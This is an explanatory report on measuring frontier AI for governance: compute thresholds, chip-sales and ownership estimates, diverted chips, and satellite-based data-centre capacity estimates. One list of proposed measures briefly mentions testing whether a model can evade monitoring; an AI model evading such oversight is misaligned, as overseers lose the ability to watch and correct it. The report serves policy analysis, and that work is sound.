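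Kaplan directed this argument at Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had proposed in November 2026 that laboratories agree on common limits based partly on pretraining loss. The argument applies less directly to the legal thresholds, because both the EU and California count reinforcement learning as training. But it is a serious problem for outsiders. An analyst who multiplies parameters by the published number of pretraining tokens will miss reinforcement learning entirely, and analysts cannot tell from chip hours how the developer divided them between the two stages.

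*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) argues that laws built around larger pretraining runs fit poorly with models that gain ability by "reasoning" at length before they answer. This reasoning happens during inference, so it takes computing every time someone uses the model. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations to work through 10,000 tokens on a question, since inference involves only the forward pass. A billion such questions take about 2 × 10²⁴ operations. None of that counts towards a training threshold, even if the model could not have answered without it.

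Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computing. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate the gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a level of ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and less than 10²⁵ after about 15 months. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, if such methods spread easily, then soon after leading models became good enough to help novices make biological weapons, the novices could have enough computing to train such models themselves.

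Kaplan thinks that as AI takes over more of the research, a developer could stay among the leaders without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in a single training run, even if it didn't limit its own pace.

Restricting computing may not stop improvements in efficiency either. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) lists 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates how much computing each took to develop. About half could have been developed under a cap set at the computing used to train GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019.

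Part of the answer is that efficiency gains depend on scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses experiments on the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer was worth about a 6-fold increase in computing at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 28-fold at 10¹⁷, and the researchers extrapolate to 91-fold at the scale of its first use in 2017. If most improvements work like this, a group with few chips will gain much less from copying them than the headline rate suggests.

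In another argument, Nesov supposes that Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and that methods Anthropic has found since then cut the requirement to a third. A rival using those methods would still need 10²⁶ FLOP, which is beyond the reach of novices. Both numbers are guesses, and if the methods keep improving, the compute requirement would only delay novices. But the threshold needed to catch dangerous models depends on numbers like these, which the public does not have.

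### A lower threshold and other measures

Anthropic supported SB 53 and its threshold of 10²⁶ as a starting point. Since June 2026 it has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵. According to IT之家, McCandlish believes that 10²⁶ alone can miss capable models, and that relying on it left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, outside regulation.

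Sacks objects that a threshold of 10²⁵ could impose costs on smaller developers and give richer laboratories an advantage. Anthropic's proposal partly addresses this by applying to large developers, and California's revenue test shows how a law can separate them from small ones. The cost depends mostly on what the law requires of a company once its model exceeds the threshold, and much less on where the threshold is set. Efficiency is the harder problem for the proposal. If efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, cutting the threshold tenfold gains roughly 15 months before models as capable as today's can again be trained below it.

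Heim and Koessler recommend that regulators update thresholds and combine them with other measures. Kaplan proposes several such measures for deciding when laboratories should slow down:

- scores that combine many tests of a finished model's abilities
- tests of whether a model can evade monitoring
- the extent to which AI speeds up AI research, and how far humans remain involved
- independent evaluators working inside the laboratories
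- a delay of some days before a laboratory uses a new model for its own AI research

The first of these builds on the method of Ho and colleagues, which places models and tests on one numerical scale even when the models have taken different tests. It would also be harder for a developer to manipulate than pretraining loss. Customers don't buy a model for its loss, so a developer can make that number look worse at almost no commercial cost. To score worse on tests of ability, the developer has to sell a worse product or cheat.

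Ability scores also help open monitoring, because anyone with access to a released model can repeat the tests without knowing its size or how many chips trained it. But outsiders have to wait for the release. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 186.3 in November 2026, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its strongest public one. Outsiders could not have measured that gap if the company hadn't disclosed it. A regulator that relied only on scores for public models would learn last about the most capable systems, which a laboratory is most likely to be using to build their successors. Compute figures can be available earlier, because the total exists before the model does.

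The two measures don't always agree. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as in 2022–25. Radar Digital reports that measured ability did not accelerate as much, and that researchers have not settled on an explanation. If the laboratories' own figures are this hard to interpret, it would be rash for a law to rely on only one of them.

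Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Developers need it for experiments, artificial data and reinforcement learning even if each final training run is modest. This suggests tracking a company's total computing and how the company divides it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing that division, along with the share of research that AI performs and how well people oversee the AI's actions. Only the company can report how it divides its computing, but outsiders can estimate the total from public evidence of chips, buildings and power connections.

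## How are AI chips counted and traced to their owners?

Chip companies report their revenue every quarter, but few report how many AI chips they sold. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* is an open database of estimates, most of which calculate the number of chips from revenue. It covers six designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and Cambricon. For Nvidia, whose chips provide about two-thirds of the computing power in the database, the estimates are within about 15 per cent of the company's own figures. For Huawei, published sources differ by a factor of four.

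### From revenue to chips

Epoch's calculation for Nvidia has five steps:

1. Take Nvidia's quarterly revenue from data centre "compute", which excludes networking equipment, and subtract a few per cent for software and cloud services.
2. Divide the rest among chip types, mostly using what Nvidia told investors. For the quarter to April 2025, for example, the company put its new Blackwell chips at nearly 70 per cent.
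3. Estimate each type's average price from press and analysts' reports.
4. Divide revenue by price to get the number of chips.
5. Multiply by each chip's speed relative to an H100 to get H100-equivalents (H100e).

Speed here means the peak number of operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which is 1,979 trillion for an H100.

Suppose Nvidia earned $10 billion in a quarter from the GB200, a common version of Blackwell. Epoch's price range for it is $33,000–42,000, so Nvidia would have sold between 238,000 and 303,000 of them. Each counts as about 2.5 H100s, so the quarter would add roughly 600,000–770,000 H100e.

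Price is the hardest input to estimate. Large buyers negotiate discounts, and Nvidia sells some chips inside complete servers, which raises its revenue per chip. The researchers therefore repeat the calculation many times, drawing prices and other inputs at random from plausible ranges. They report the median and a 90 per cent confidence interval, which for most chips extends from about two-thirds of the median to 1.5 times the median.

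### Checking the count against Nvidia's own

In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave outsiders a rare chance to test the method. He said Nvidia had sold 4 million Hopper-generation chips (the H100 and H200) outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. But when Epoch split Nvidia's reported revenue by chip type, it attributed about $126 billion to Hopper.

| Average price assumed | Chips, if revenue was $100 billion | Chips, if revenue was $126 billion |
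|---|---|---|
| $22,000 | 4.5 million | 5.7 million |
| $25,000 | 4.0 million | 5.0 million |
| $30,000 | 3.3 million | 4.2 million |
| $35,000 | 2.9 million | 3.6 million |

With revenue of $126 billion, raising the assumed price per chip from $25,000 to $30,000 lowers the estimated count by more than 800,000 chips. Both prices fall within the range that analysts and journalists have reported. Rounding, server parts, sales of a cheaper chip that Epoch doesn't count separately, or a wrong split between chip generations could each explain part of the $26 billion gap. Epoch settled on average prices that fall from about $31,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025.

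The totals through October 2025, again without China, compare as follows:

| Generation | Epoch's estimate | Nvidia's figure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4.3 million | 4 million | +8% |
| Blackwell | 2.54 million | 3 million | −15% |
| Both | 6.84 million | 7 million | −2% |

The two errors nearly cancel out in the number of chips, but not in computing power. If each Blackwell chip counts as 2.5 H100s, Epoch's total for computing power is about 7 per cent below what Nvidia's figures imply.

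Huang spoke of 6 million Blackwell GPUs, but he was counting pieces of silicon. Each finished chip contains two, so his figure corresponds to 3 million chips, half of what a literal reading would suggest.

The Hopper figures agree partly because Epoch adjusted its price assumptions to match Nvidia's count. In January 2026, Epoch fixed a coding error that had made prices too high. The corrected count exceeded Nvidia's, so Epoch raised its price assumptions, which almost cancelled out the correction. The Blackwell gap, which Epoch left unresolved, is a better guide to the method's accuracy.

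### Google, Amazon and Huawei

Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and buys them from the chip company Broadcom. Epoch starts with Broadcom's AI chip revenue, about $20 billion in 2025, and attributes roughly $12 billion of it to Google. TPU prices aren't public, so Epoch estimates what a TPU costs to make and adds Broadcom's profit margin. This gives a price of $9,800–14,700 for the newest model in 2025, while one research firm had estimated $8,000.

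Epoch relies heavily on conversations with experts to divide that money among TPU generations. In January 2026 it revised both this split and the margins, which raised its estimates of the number of TPUs by 5 per cent and of their computing power by 36 per cent.

The Amazon estimate was further off. Epoch at first put the number of Trainium2 chips at about 2.5 million, based largely on the data centres Amazon had built for Anthropic. In February 2026 Amazon disclosed that 1.4 million had "landed", which could mean either delivered or running. Epoch cut its figure the next month and recorded the change in a public log.

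Epoch chooses among outside estimates for Huawei. For 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, the brokerage Bernstein 700,000, and the US Commerce Department only 200,000, a figure that may cover just the chips made entirely in China. Epoch uses 800,000, which comes to 530,000 H100e with a 90 per cent interval of 450,000–620,000. That interval looks too narrow, because Bernstein's figures include fewer of the faster model and would give roughly 400,000 H100e, which is below the bottom of the range.

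Chips from Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, are easier to count because the company is publicly listed and gives unit sales in its annual report. It sold 117,436 chips in 2025. Epoch subtracts an estimated 7,200 small embedded chips, which leaves about 110,000 for data centres.

### H100-equivalents and TIVs

H100e lets an analyst add up different chips, much as SIPRI's trend-indicator value (TIV) does for different weapons. But a TIV reflects many features of a weapon, while an H100e figure uses only one number from a chip's specifications.

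| | TIV | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| What one unit holds constant | Military resource, in 1990 production costs | Peak speed on 8-bit numbers |
| Can a reader recompute it? | Not fully; the criteria are unpublished | Yes, from the chip's specifications |
| Effect of age | Used weapons count for 40 or 66 per cent | None |
| Effect of the price paid | None | None |
| Main omissions | Software, services, the user's skill | Memory, networking, software, actual use |

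An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and an H100 has 80, but each counts as one H100e. Memory matters a great deal for running large models. In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. Its *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year on this index, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

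**Networking.** A thousand chips wired together can train one large model much better than a thousand chips in separate offices, but both groups have the same total in H100 equivalents (H100e). Networking equipment brings in 15–20 per cent of Nvidia's data centre revenue, and Epoch mostly ignores it when counting chips.

A chip's value in H100s depends on the number format used for the comparison. Cambricon's main chip reportedly performs 512 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, or 0.26 of an H100. By its reported 16-bit speed, it would be 0.35 of an H100. The difference is larger for a chip that can't do 8-bit arithmetic, because *AI Chip Owners*, a companion database from Epoch AI, divides its 16-bit speed by the H100's 8-bit speed.

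Epoch adds up chip deliveries since 2022 and treats the total as the existing stock, without subtracting chips that have worn out. It expects the overcount to be small while sales grow as fast as they do now. If growth slows, the overcount will increase. SIPRI also adds up arms deliveries over a period, but doesn't present the total as the weapons a country now has.

H100e measures only speed, and prices suggest that it can miss other things buyers value. Nvidia designed the H20, a much slower Hopper chip, to comply with US export rules for China. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a report on chip smuggling, China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, equal to about 220,000 H100e. Chinese buyers therefore paid roughly $80,000 per H100e, while customers elsewhere paid about $25,000. Chinese buyers had few alternatives, which explains some of the difference, but H100e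 may also undervalue the H20.

### The world total

Epoch AI estimates that about 20 million H100e had been delivered by the end of 2025, more than half of it sold that year. Published totals go out of date quickly. Epoch's first release, *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* (January 2026), gave a total of "more than 15 million", and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives 17.1 million.

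The total of 20 million has no uncertainty interval. Multiplying and dividing it by the usual factor of 1.5 would give 13–30 million, but the true range is probably narrower because Nvidia's part is well documented. The total includes chips that customers have received but not yet installed. It leaves out chips from smaller designers, which Epoch thinks account for less than 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power.

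In *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, Emberson finds that the total stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. A newer summary from Epoch finds that the number of chips sold per quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. If sales continued to grow 2.5-fold a year, customers would receive more than 25 million H100e in 2026, and the stock would pass 45 million by the end of the year.

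### From owners to users

Epoch divides Nvidia's chips among owners by starting with Nvidia's statements that the largest cloud companies bring in about half of its data centre revenue. It then takes estimates of individual companies' 2024 purchases by analysts at Bloomberg and Omdia, extends those shares into 2025, and compares them with each company's capital spending. Meta's share, for example, had been 11 per cent, but its capital spending then grew so fast that keeping the share constant would have meant a smaller fraction of that spending was going to Nvidia, so Epoch raised the share to 13 per cent. Epoch assigns 21 per cent to Microsoft and about 9 per cent each to Amazon and Google.

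Epoch attributes the chips that Google and Amazon design to those companies, and Huawei's chips to a single category for all Chinese companies. On this basis, it finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

"Owner" is used informally here, since outside investors may hold part of a data centre that Epoch credits entirely to a technology company. The ranges for two owners can also overlap even when their order is fairly certain. If Nvidia sold more chips than the researchers estimate, both owners have more than estimated, and the one with the higher estimate probably still has more than the other.

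The companies that develop the leading models are often tenants. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use, so in the owners data those chips belong to Microsoft, Amazon, Google and other cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five developers had for research, training and inference in December 2025:

| Developer | Median (H100e) | 90% interval |
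|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates OpenAI's chip total from the 1.9 gigawatts of computing that the company disclosed using at the end of 2025. It assumes that OpenAI's new chips each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling, which gives about 945 H100e per megawatt, or 1.8 million in all. Small adjustments lower this to 1.74 million. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion of cloud spending gives 1.64 million, so the estimate is fairly solid.

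The estimate of Anthropic's capacity, 1.4 gigawatts, is less reliable. It comes from a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for investors. It would give Anthropic about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic's reported cloud spending was only 42 per cent of OpenAI's. The memo could be wrong, but Anthropic may also have grown mostly late in the year, and it uses many Google and Amazon chips, which are cheaper.

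The ranges for DeepMind and Meta's laboratory are wide for a different reason. Outsiders don't know how their parent companies divide chips among frontier research, advertising systems and cloud customers.

The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e, less than a third of the world's stock. The ranking may already have changed. A summary in Epoch AI's *Publications* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $6.8 billion in all of 2025.

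### How much does each country have?

Estimates of China's share range from 5 to 15 per cent, mostly because they measure different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* counts what Chinese companies own, and Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* calculates the share from the same data, measured in gigawatts. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises an estimate, based on customs records, of where chips ended up. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers large clusters its researchers could identify.

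| What the estimate measures | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership at the end of 2025, in H100e | At least 71% | Just over 5% |
| Ownership, in gigawatts | – | About 11% |
| Where chips ended up since 2022, in H100e | 72% | About 10% |
| Location of known large clusters, early 2025 | 75% | 15% |

Chinese companies' share doubles when it is measured in electrical power, because they have more of the slower chips, which need more electricity for the same work. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, reports the same effect in the customs data, where China has about 18 per cent of the chips but 10 per cent of the computing power. The American share of new computing power rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026.

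Epoch gives no uncertainty intervals for its headline shares. You also can't tell who benefits from a data centre by its location, since American companies build data centres abroad and Chinese companies rent computing power outside China. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese part of Epoch's cluster data as a lower bound because so little of China's infrastructure is publicly documented.

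### Customs records and export licences

Customs records can provide some information about AI chips because companies package nearly all the advanced ones in Taiwan, so most of the world's supply leaves from there. But the international product codes are too broad to separate AI chips from ordinary processors and personal computers, according to a note on the World Trade Atlas, a trade data website, about its own figures. An increase in trade value may mean more chips or more expensive ones, and a server that passes through two countries can be counted twice in trade totals.

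Comparing two countries' records of the same trade can expose a gap, as it does with the UN arms register. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Such gaps can have innocent causes, for example, one country may record where the goods were made and the other where they were going next. The data are consistent with smuggling but don't identify individual chips.

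The United States has allowed some sales to China of chips just below its best, and the export licences now depend on chip counts. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), applicants must certify that total shipments to China will not exceed 50 per cent of equivalent shipments to users in the United States. Outsiders can't check whether H200 shipments stay within this limit, because Nvidia doesn't report H200 sales separately from H100 sales and Epoch counts the two together.

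As with arms, a licence doesn't prove delivery. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026), a commentary relaying Reuters reporting, describes about 600,000 H200s stored in Hong Kong in November 2026 because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. A count based on licences could credit mainland China with 600,000 H100e that weren't in its data centres, equal to about half of everything it acquired legally or made itself through 2025.

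### Chips diverted despite export controls

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch used indictments and press investigations covering 2024 and 2025 to compile allegations of diverted or missing chips, which add up to about 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for nine-tenths of that total. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, though the indictment explicitly describes only $510 million worth as having reached China. In the other, Bloomberg reported that the cloud company Megaspeed had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had imported. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations.

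Court cases cover only the diverted chips that someone noticed. To estimate the rest, Epoch assumes that investigators and journalists detect about 25 per cent of diversion, and gives a range of 10–80 per cent in the text and 10–60 per cent in a footnote. This guess draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and it largely determines the result. If 200,000 H100e of the alleged total did reach China, the full amount would be 250,000 at a detection rate of 80 per cent and 2 million at 10 per cent.

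| Estimate of diverted chips, through 2025 | Median (H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| From alleged diversions | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| From reports on resale inside China | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Epoch's combination | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

The resale estimate multiplies the reported number of sellers by what each might sell in a year. Epoch then averages random draws from the two estimates, which makes the combined range narrower than either. The narrower range would be reasonable if the two estimates' errors were independent, but both use some of the same press reports and probably count some of the same chips.

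Other estimates are close, but they also share sources. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, estimates that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000–800,000. The newsletter ChinaTalk extended that figure to 452,000 H100e through 2025, and Epoch's resale estimate draws on the same CNAS model. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of more than 450,000 chips for 2024–25, which is close to Epoch's median of 466,000 when Epoch counts chips instead of H100e.

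The owners data leave diverted chips out of China's total. Through 2025 China had acquired about 1.2 million H100e by legal import or domestic production, about 6 per cent of the world's 20 million. Adding Epoch's range for diverted chips raises that share to between 7 and 14 per cent, with a middle value of 9. These figures still omit chips in other countries that Chinese companies use over the internet, a practice US rules generally allowed as of April 2026. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government needs a "Know Your Customer" scheme (which requires sellers to identify their buyers) or something similar to enforce its existing policies and learn how people get around them.

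## What can satellite images and permits show about AI data centres?

Analysts can use satellite images and permits to follow the construction of a large AI data centre and estimate how much power its computers can draw, usually to within a factor of 1.4. Their estimates of the chips inside are less certain, and images don't show who uses the chips or what for. Epoch AI maintains the most detailed public dataset of these sites. The dataset covered about 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026.

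### Finding a site

Epoch AI treats buildings as one AI data centre if they are near each other (usually within 10 km), share an owner or operator, and contain chips specialised for AI. Its dataset has 96 such sites, with a combined IT power of 15.1 gigawatts.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers find data centres. They usually start with a company announcement, a news report or another database, and then look for the site in satellite images. For example, after the New York Times reported on Amazon data centres in Mississippi, they searched images of Madison County, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and compared the buildings there with an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. They sometimes find sites by accident. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in Ohio, they found an Amazon data centre and a Microsoft one.

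From above, a data centre looks a lot like a warehouse, so the researchers look for three features together:

- cooling equipment, which appears as rectangular units with fans on top, on the roof or beside the building
- backup generators, usually diesel, in a row along the building
- a substation, which in the United States is an open grey lot full of electrical equipment but in China is often inside a building of its own

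Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites have pixels 10 metres wide. They are sharp enough to show when land was cleared and roofs were built, but a large cooling fan is smaller than one pixel. To count fans, the researchers buy images with pixels of 30 centimetres or less.

Permits give some information that satellite images don't. A data centre normally needs an air quality permit because its diesel generators pollute the air, and the permit lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Companies often install enough backup power to run the whole site at its peak, so analysts can estimate the site's power from the generators' total capacity. This method is becoming less reliable because some of the largest AI data centres have much less backup power than they would need to do this. Permit applications can also include blueprints and the number of buildings planned,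 which lets analysts estimate a site's future size before anyone has cleared the land.

Companies disclose some figures themselves. For example, the 2024 impact report from Crusoe, the developer of the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, gives the site's power capacity and number of chips. Oracle owns the site, and OpenAI uses it.

### From fans to megawatts

Nearly all the electricity that a computer uses turns into heat, so equipment that can remove 100 megawatts of heat suggests computers that draw nearly 100 megawatts. Epoch compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that a unit's capacity depends closely on features visible from above, such as the number and diameter of its fans. It uses that relationship in two formulas:

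IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting. Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of the whole site's power capacity to its IT power. Unless it has better evidence, Epoch assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else.

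One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch's model gives them a combined cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, or about 30 megawatts per tower. A permit document puts the towers' nominal water flow at 144,480 gallons per minute. By an industry rule of thumb, every 3 gallons per minute provide one "cooling tower ton", a unit equal to 4,396 watts of heat removed:

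144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts = 211.7 megawatts

The two results differ by less than 1 per cent. However, both measure the heat that the towers can remove, and the computers draw somewhat less power than that. Cooling capacity lies between IT power and total facility power, so with a peak PUE of 1.2, the building's IT power would be between 175 and 210 megawatts. The permit confirms the estimate of cooling capacity, but not the later steps of the calculation.

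### From megawatts to chips

If a company discloses how many chips a site has, Epoch can calculate the power from the chips:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × IT overhead

The IT overhead, which Epoch sets at 1.14, covers computing equipment outside the AI servers. Epoch trusts this method more than the cooling model, but it seldom has the number of chips. Usually it has to work in the other direction:

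number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

The server overhead covers the processors, memory and networking that share a server with the AI chips. For servers that don't use Nvidia chips, Epoch combines the two overheads into a single factor of 1.74. The last step converts the chips into H100e:

H100e = number of chips × operations per second per chip ÷ 1.979 × 10¹⁵

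Suppose a building has 100 megawatts of IT power, its chips draw 1,000 watts each, and total IT power is 1.74 times what the chips draw. The building then has room for about 57,500 chips. If each chip is 2.5 times as fast as an H100, the building can hold about 144,000 H100 equivalents (H100e).

The type of chip matters a great deal here, and nobody can see it from above. Epoch infers it from estimates of which chips the owner was buying about three months before the building opened. The results for some well-known sites show how much the answer depends on it:

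| Site | Chip owner | IT power (MW) | H100e | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 946 | 1,112,000 | 1,175 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,237 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 789 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 1,209 |
| Horinger, China | Huawei | 170 | 81,000 | 476 |

New Carlisle has the most power in the dataset but ranks third in computing capacity, because Amazon fills it with chips it designed itself, which do less computing per watt. An analyst who mistook Horinger's Huawei chips for Nvidia's would overestimate its computing capacity by a factor of about two and a half.

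Epoch also publishes a cost for each site, which it calculates by multiplying the site's IT power by $38 billion per gigawatt, whatever the hardware. The cost figures therefore add no new evidence about a site.

### How accurate are the estimates?

Epoch reports that its estimate of IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 per cent of the time. For a site estimated at 200 megawatts, that is a range of 143 to 280 megawatts.

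The evidence for this is encouraging but limited. In the two cases where Epoch obtained the actual cooling capacity, its model was almost exactly right. In other cases, Epoch compared the model's estimates with figures such as those based on the number of chips, and the estimates were between 77 and 118 per cent of those figures. But Epoch had adjusted the model using the same reference data, and the errors were larger before the adjustment. Sites not used in the adjustment would provide a better test. The product specifications also show that larger errors are possible, since a cooling unit's real capacity can be half or double the model's prediction depending on how the operator runs it.

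Using several sources for one site reduces the risk of error. For Stargate Abilene, Epoch has six estimates of total facility power, some from direct reports and others from its cooling and chip models. They range from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch chose 147 because it judged that estimate the most trustworthy. If the highest estimate were right, Epoch's figure would be 23 per cent too low.

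The worst error that Epoch describes came from misidentifying equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers, and their model gave an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts. They noticed the mistake because they considered that figure unrealistic for a building of that size. If the estimate had been only 50 per cent too high, they might well have accepted it.

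The factor of 1.4 applies only to power. Estimating the number of chips from power adds another error, as Epoch's overestimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips showed. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz warned in late 2024 that the number of chips, their type and their power consumption are all hard to determine from satellite images. Analysts have since made good progress on estimating power, but the number and type of chips are still hard to determine.

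Forecasts can also be wrong because companies change their plans. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) predicted that Colossus 2 would be the most powerful AI data centre of 2026, with 1.4 million H100e. It ranks first, but with about 1.1 million.

### Comparing images with what companies say

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tests how well satellite images can be used to check companies' claims about their data centres. Its author also worked on Epoch's dataset, so it isn't an independent review of Epoch's method.

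One of its two cases is a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The developer, Khazna, announced on 21 April 2025 that the "steel structures" were complete. An image taken on 3 April shows that builders had not finished the foundations, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but its change of schedule is less open to interpretation. In October 2024 the company said the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025, but the following April it gave a date of December 2026 for the first phase alone.

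The other case is xAI's first Colossus data centre, in Memphis, Tennessee. Officials had offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but a photograph taken from an aeroplane on 31 March 2025 showed 35. The Federation of American Scientists calls this a clear violation. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and in July it received approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October shows 12.

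Turbines suit this kind of check because they stand outdoors where anyone can count them, and a public document set the limit. Epoch's power estimate for the same site was much less exact, ranging from roughly 200 to 500 megawatts. The published capacity of 300 megawatts falls within that range, but the range is so wide that the match is weak evidence of the estimate's accuracy.

Satellite images are also better at showing construction than use. Once a data centre opens, little changes on the outside except the cars in the car park. The Federation of American Scientists suggests thermal images as a next step, since roofs, chillers and substations give off heat. In March 2026 the British company SatVu launched a satellite that takes thermal images with a resolution of up to 3.5 metres, which should be enough to pick out a single building. Epoch already uses thermal images from drones to tell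 whether some sites are running, but the drones have to fly close to the site.

### Horinger, where permits are not public

Countries, and even local authorities, differ in which permits they publish. In China, analysts have to rely more on images and on what officials and companies choose to announce. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) report in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* that published estimates of the country's total data centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells the dataset that the paper introduces.

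Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI sites in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch estimated its capacity. The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-storey buildings, but those in the North zone have far fewer cooling towers. Modern AI servers can produce more than ten times as much heat in the same space as ordinary ones, so the researchers concluded that the North zone probably has no powerful AI chips and excluded it. Using a cooling model, they estimated that the four finished buildings in the other two zones have 286 megawatts of IT power.

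The researchers then had to work out which of the four buildings were running. One image shows what looks like water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, some of the fans have coloured "ghosts" because the satellite records different colours at slightly different moments and the blades have moved in between. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses this evidence to date the opening of the first building to June 2025 and two more to May and August 2026. The fourth showed no sign of running. It had passed a completion step, according to a local government notice from September, so Epoch allowed three months for installing servers and expects it to open in December.

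Epoch multiplies the buildings' capacity by 76 per cent, which is the reported share of server racks in use across the Horinger New Area and does not come from the images. This lowers the estimate for the four buildings from 286 to 216 megawatts and puts the three running ones at 170. But the New Area also has data centres for banks and telephone companies, so Huawei's buildings could be much fuller or emptier than the average. If they were full, the estimate would rise by almost a third.

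Epoch infers from Huawei's chip sales that the three buildings contain about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together these come to 81,000 H100e, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36,000–141,000. Cottier and Bye consider this estimate plausible because it would require only 11 per cent of the 910C chips that Epoch thinks Huawei had sold. This check does little more than rule out impossible numbers, since an estimate twice as high would also pass. The sales estimates are also among the weakest in Epoch's chip data.

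Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports two further checks on the power, 304 megawatts from the substation and 230 from the backup generators. The 286-megawatt figure lies between them, but if 304 megawatts is the most the substation can supply to the whole site, it could not support 286 megawatts of computers. Even with a peak PUE of 1.2, the site would need 343 megawatts. The substation could support the 216 megawatts that Epoch gets after adjusting for empty racks.

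The New Area has 62 data centre projects at various stages, and local authorities put its total AI computing capacity at 146,000 petaflops (one petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations per second), according to El Español's *China 'coloniza' Mongolia con centros de datos y tecnología punta* (2026). Epoch estimates 160,000 petaflops for Huawei's three buildings alone. Both figures could be right if the officials counted operations on 16-bit numbers, which typically gives about half the 8-bit figure Epoch uses. Otherwise, either Epoch's estimate is too high or the official total is incomplete.

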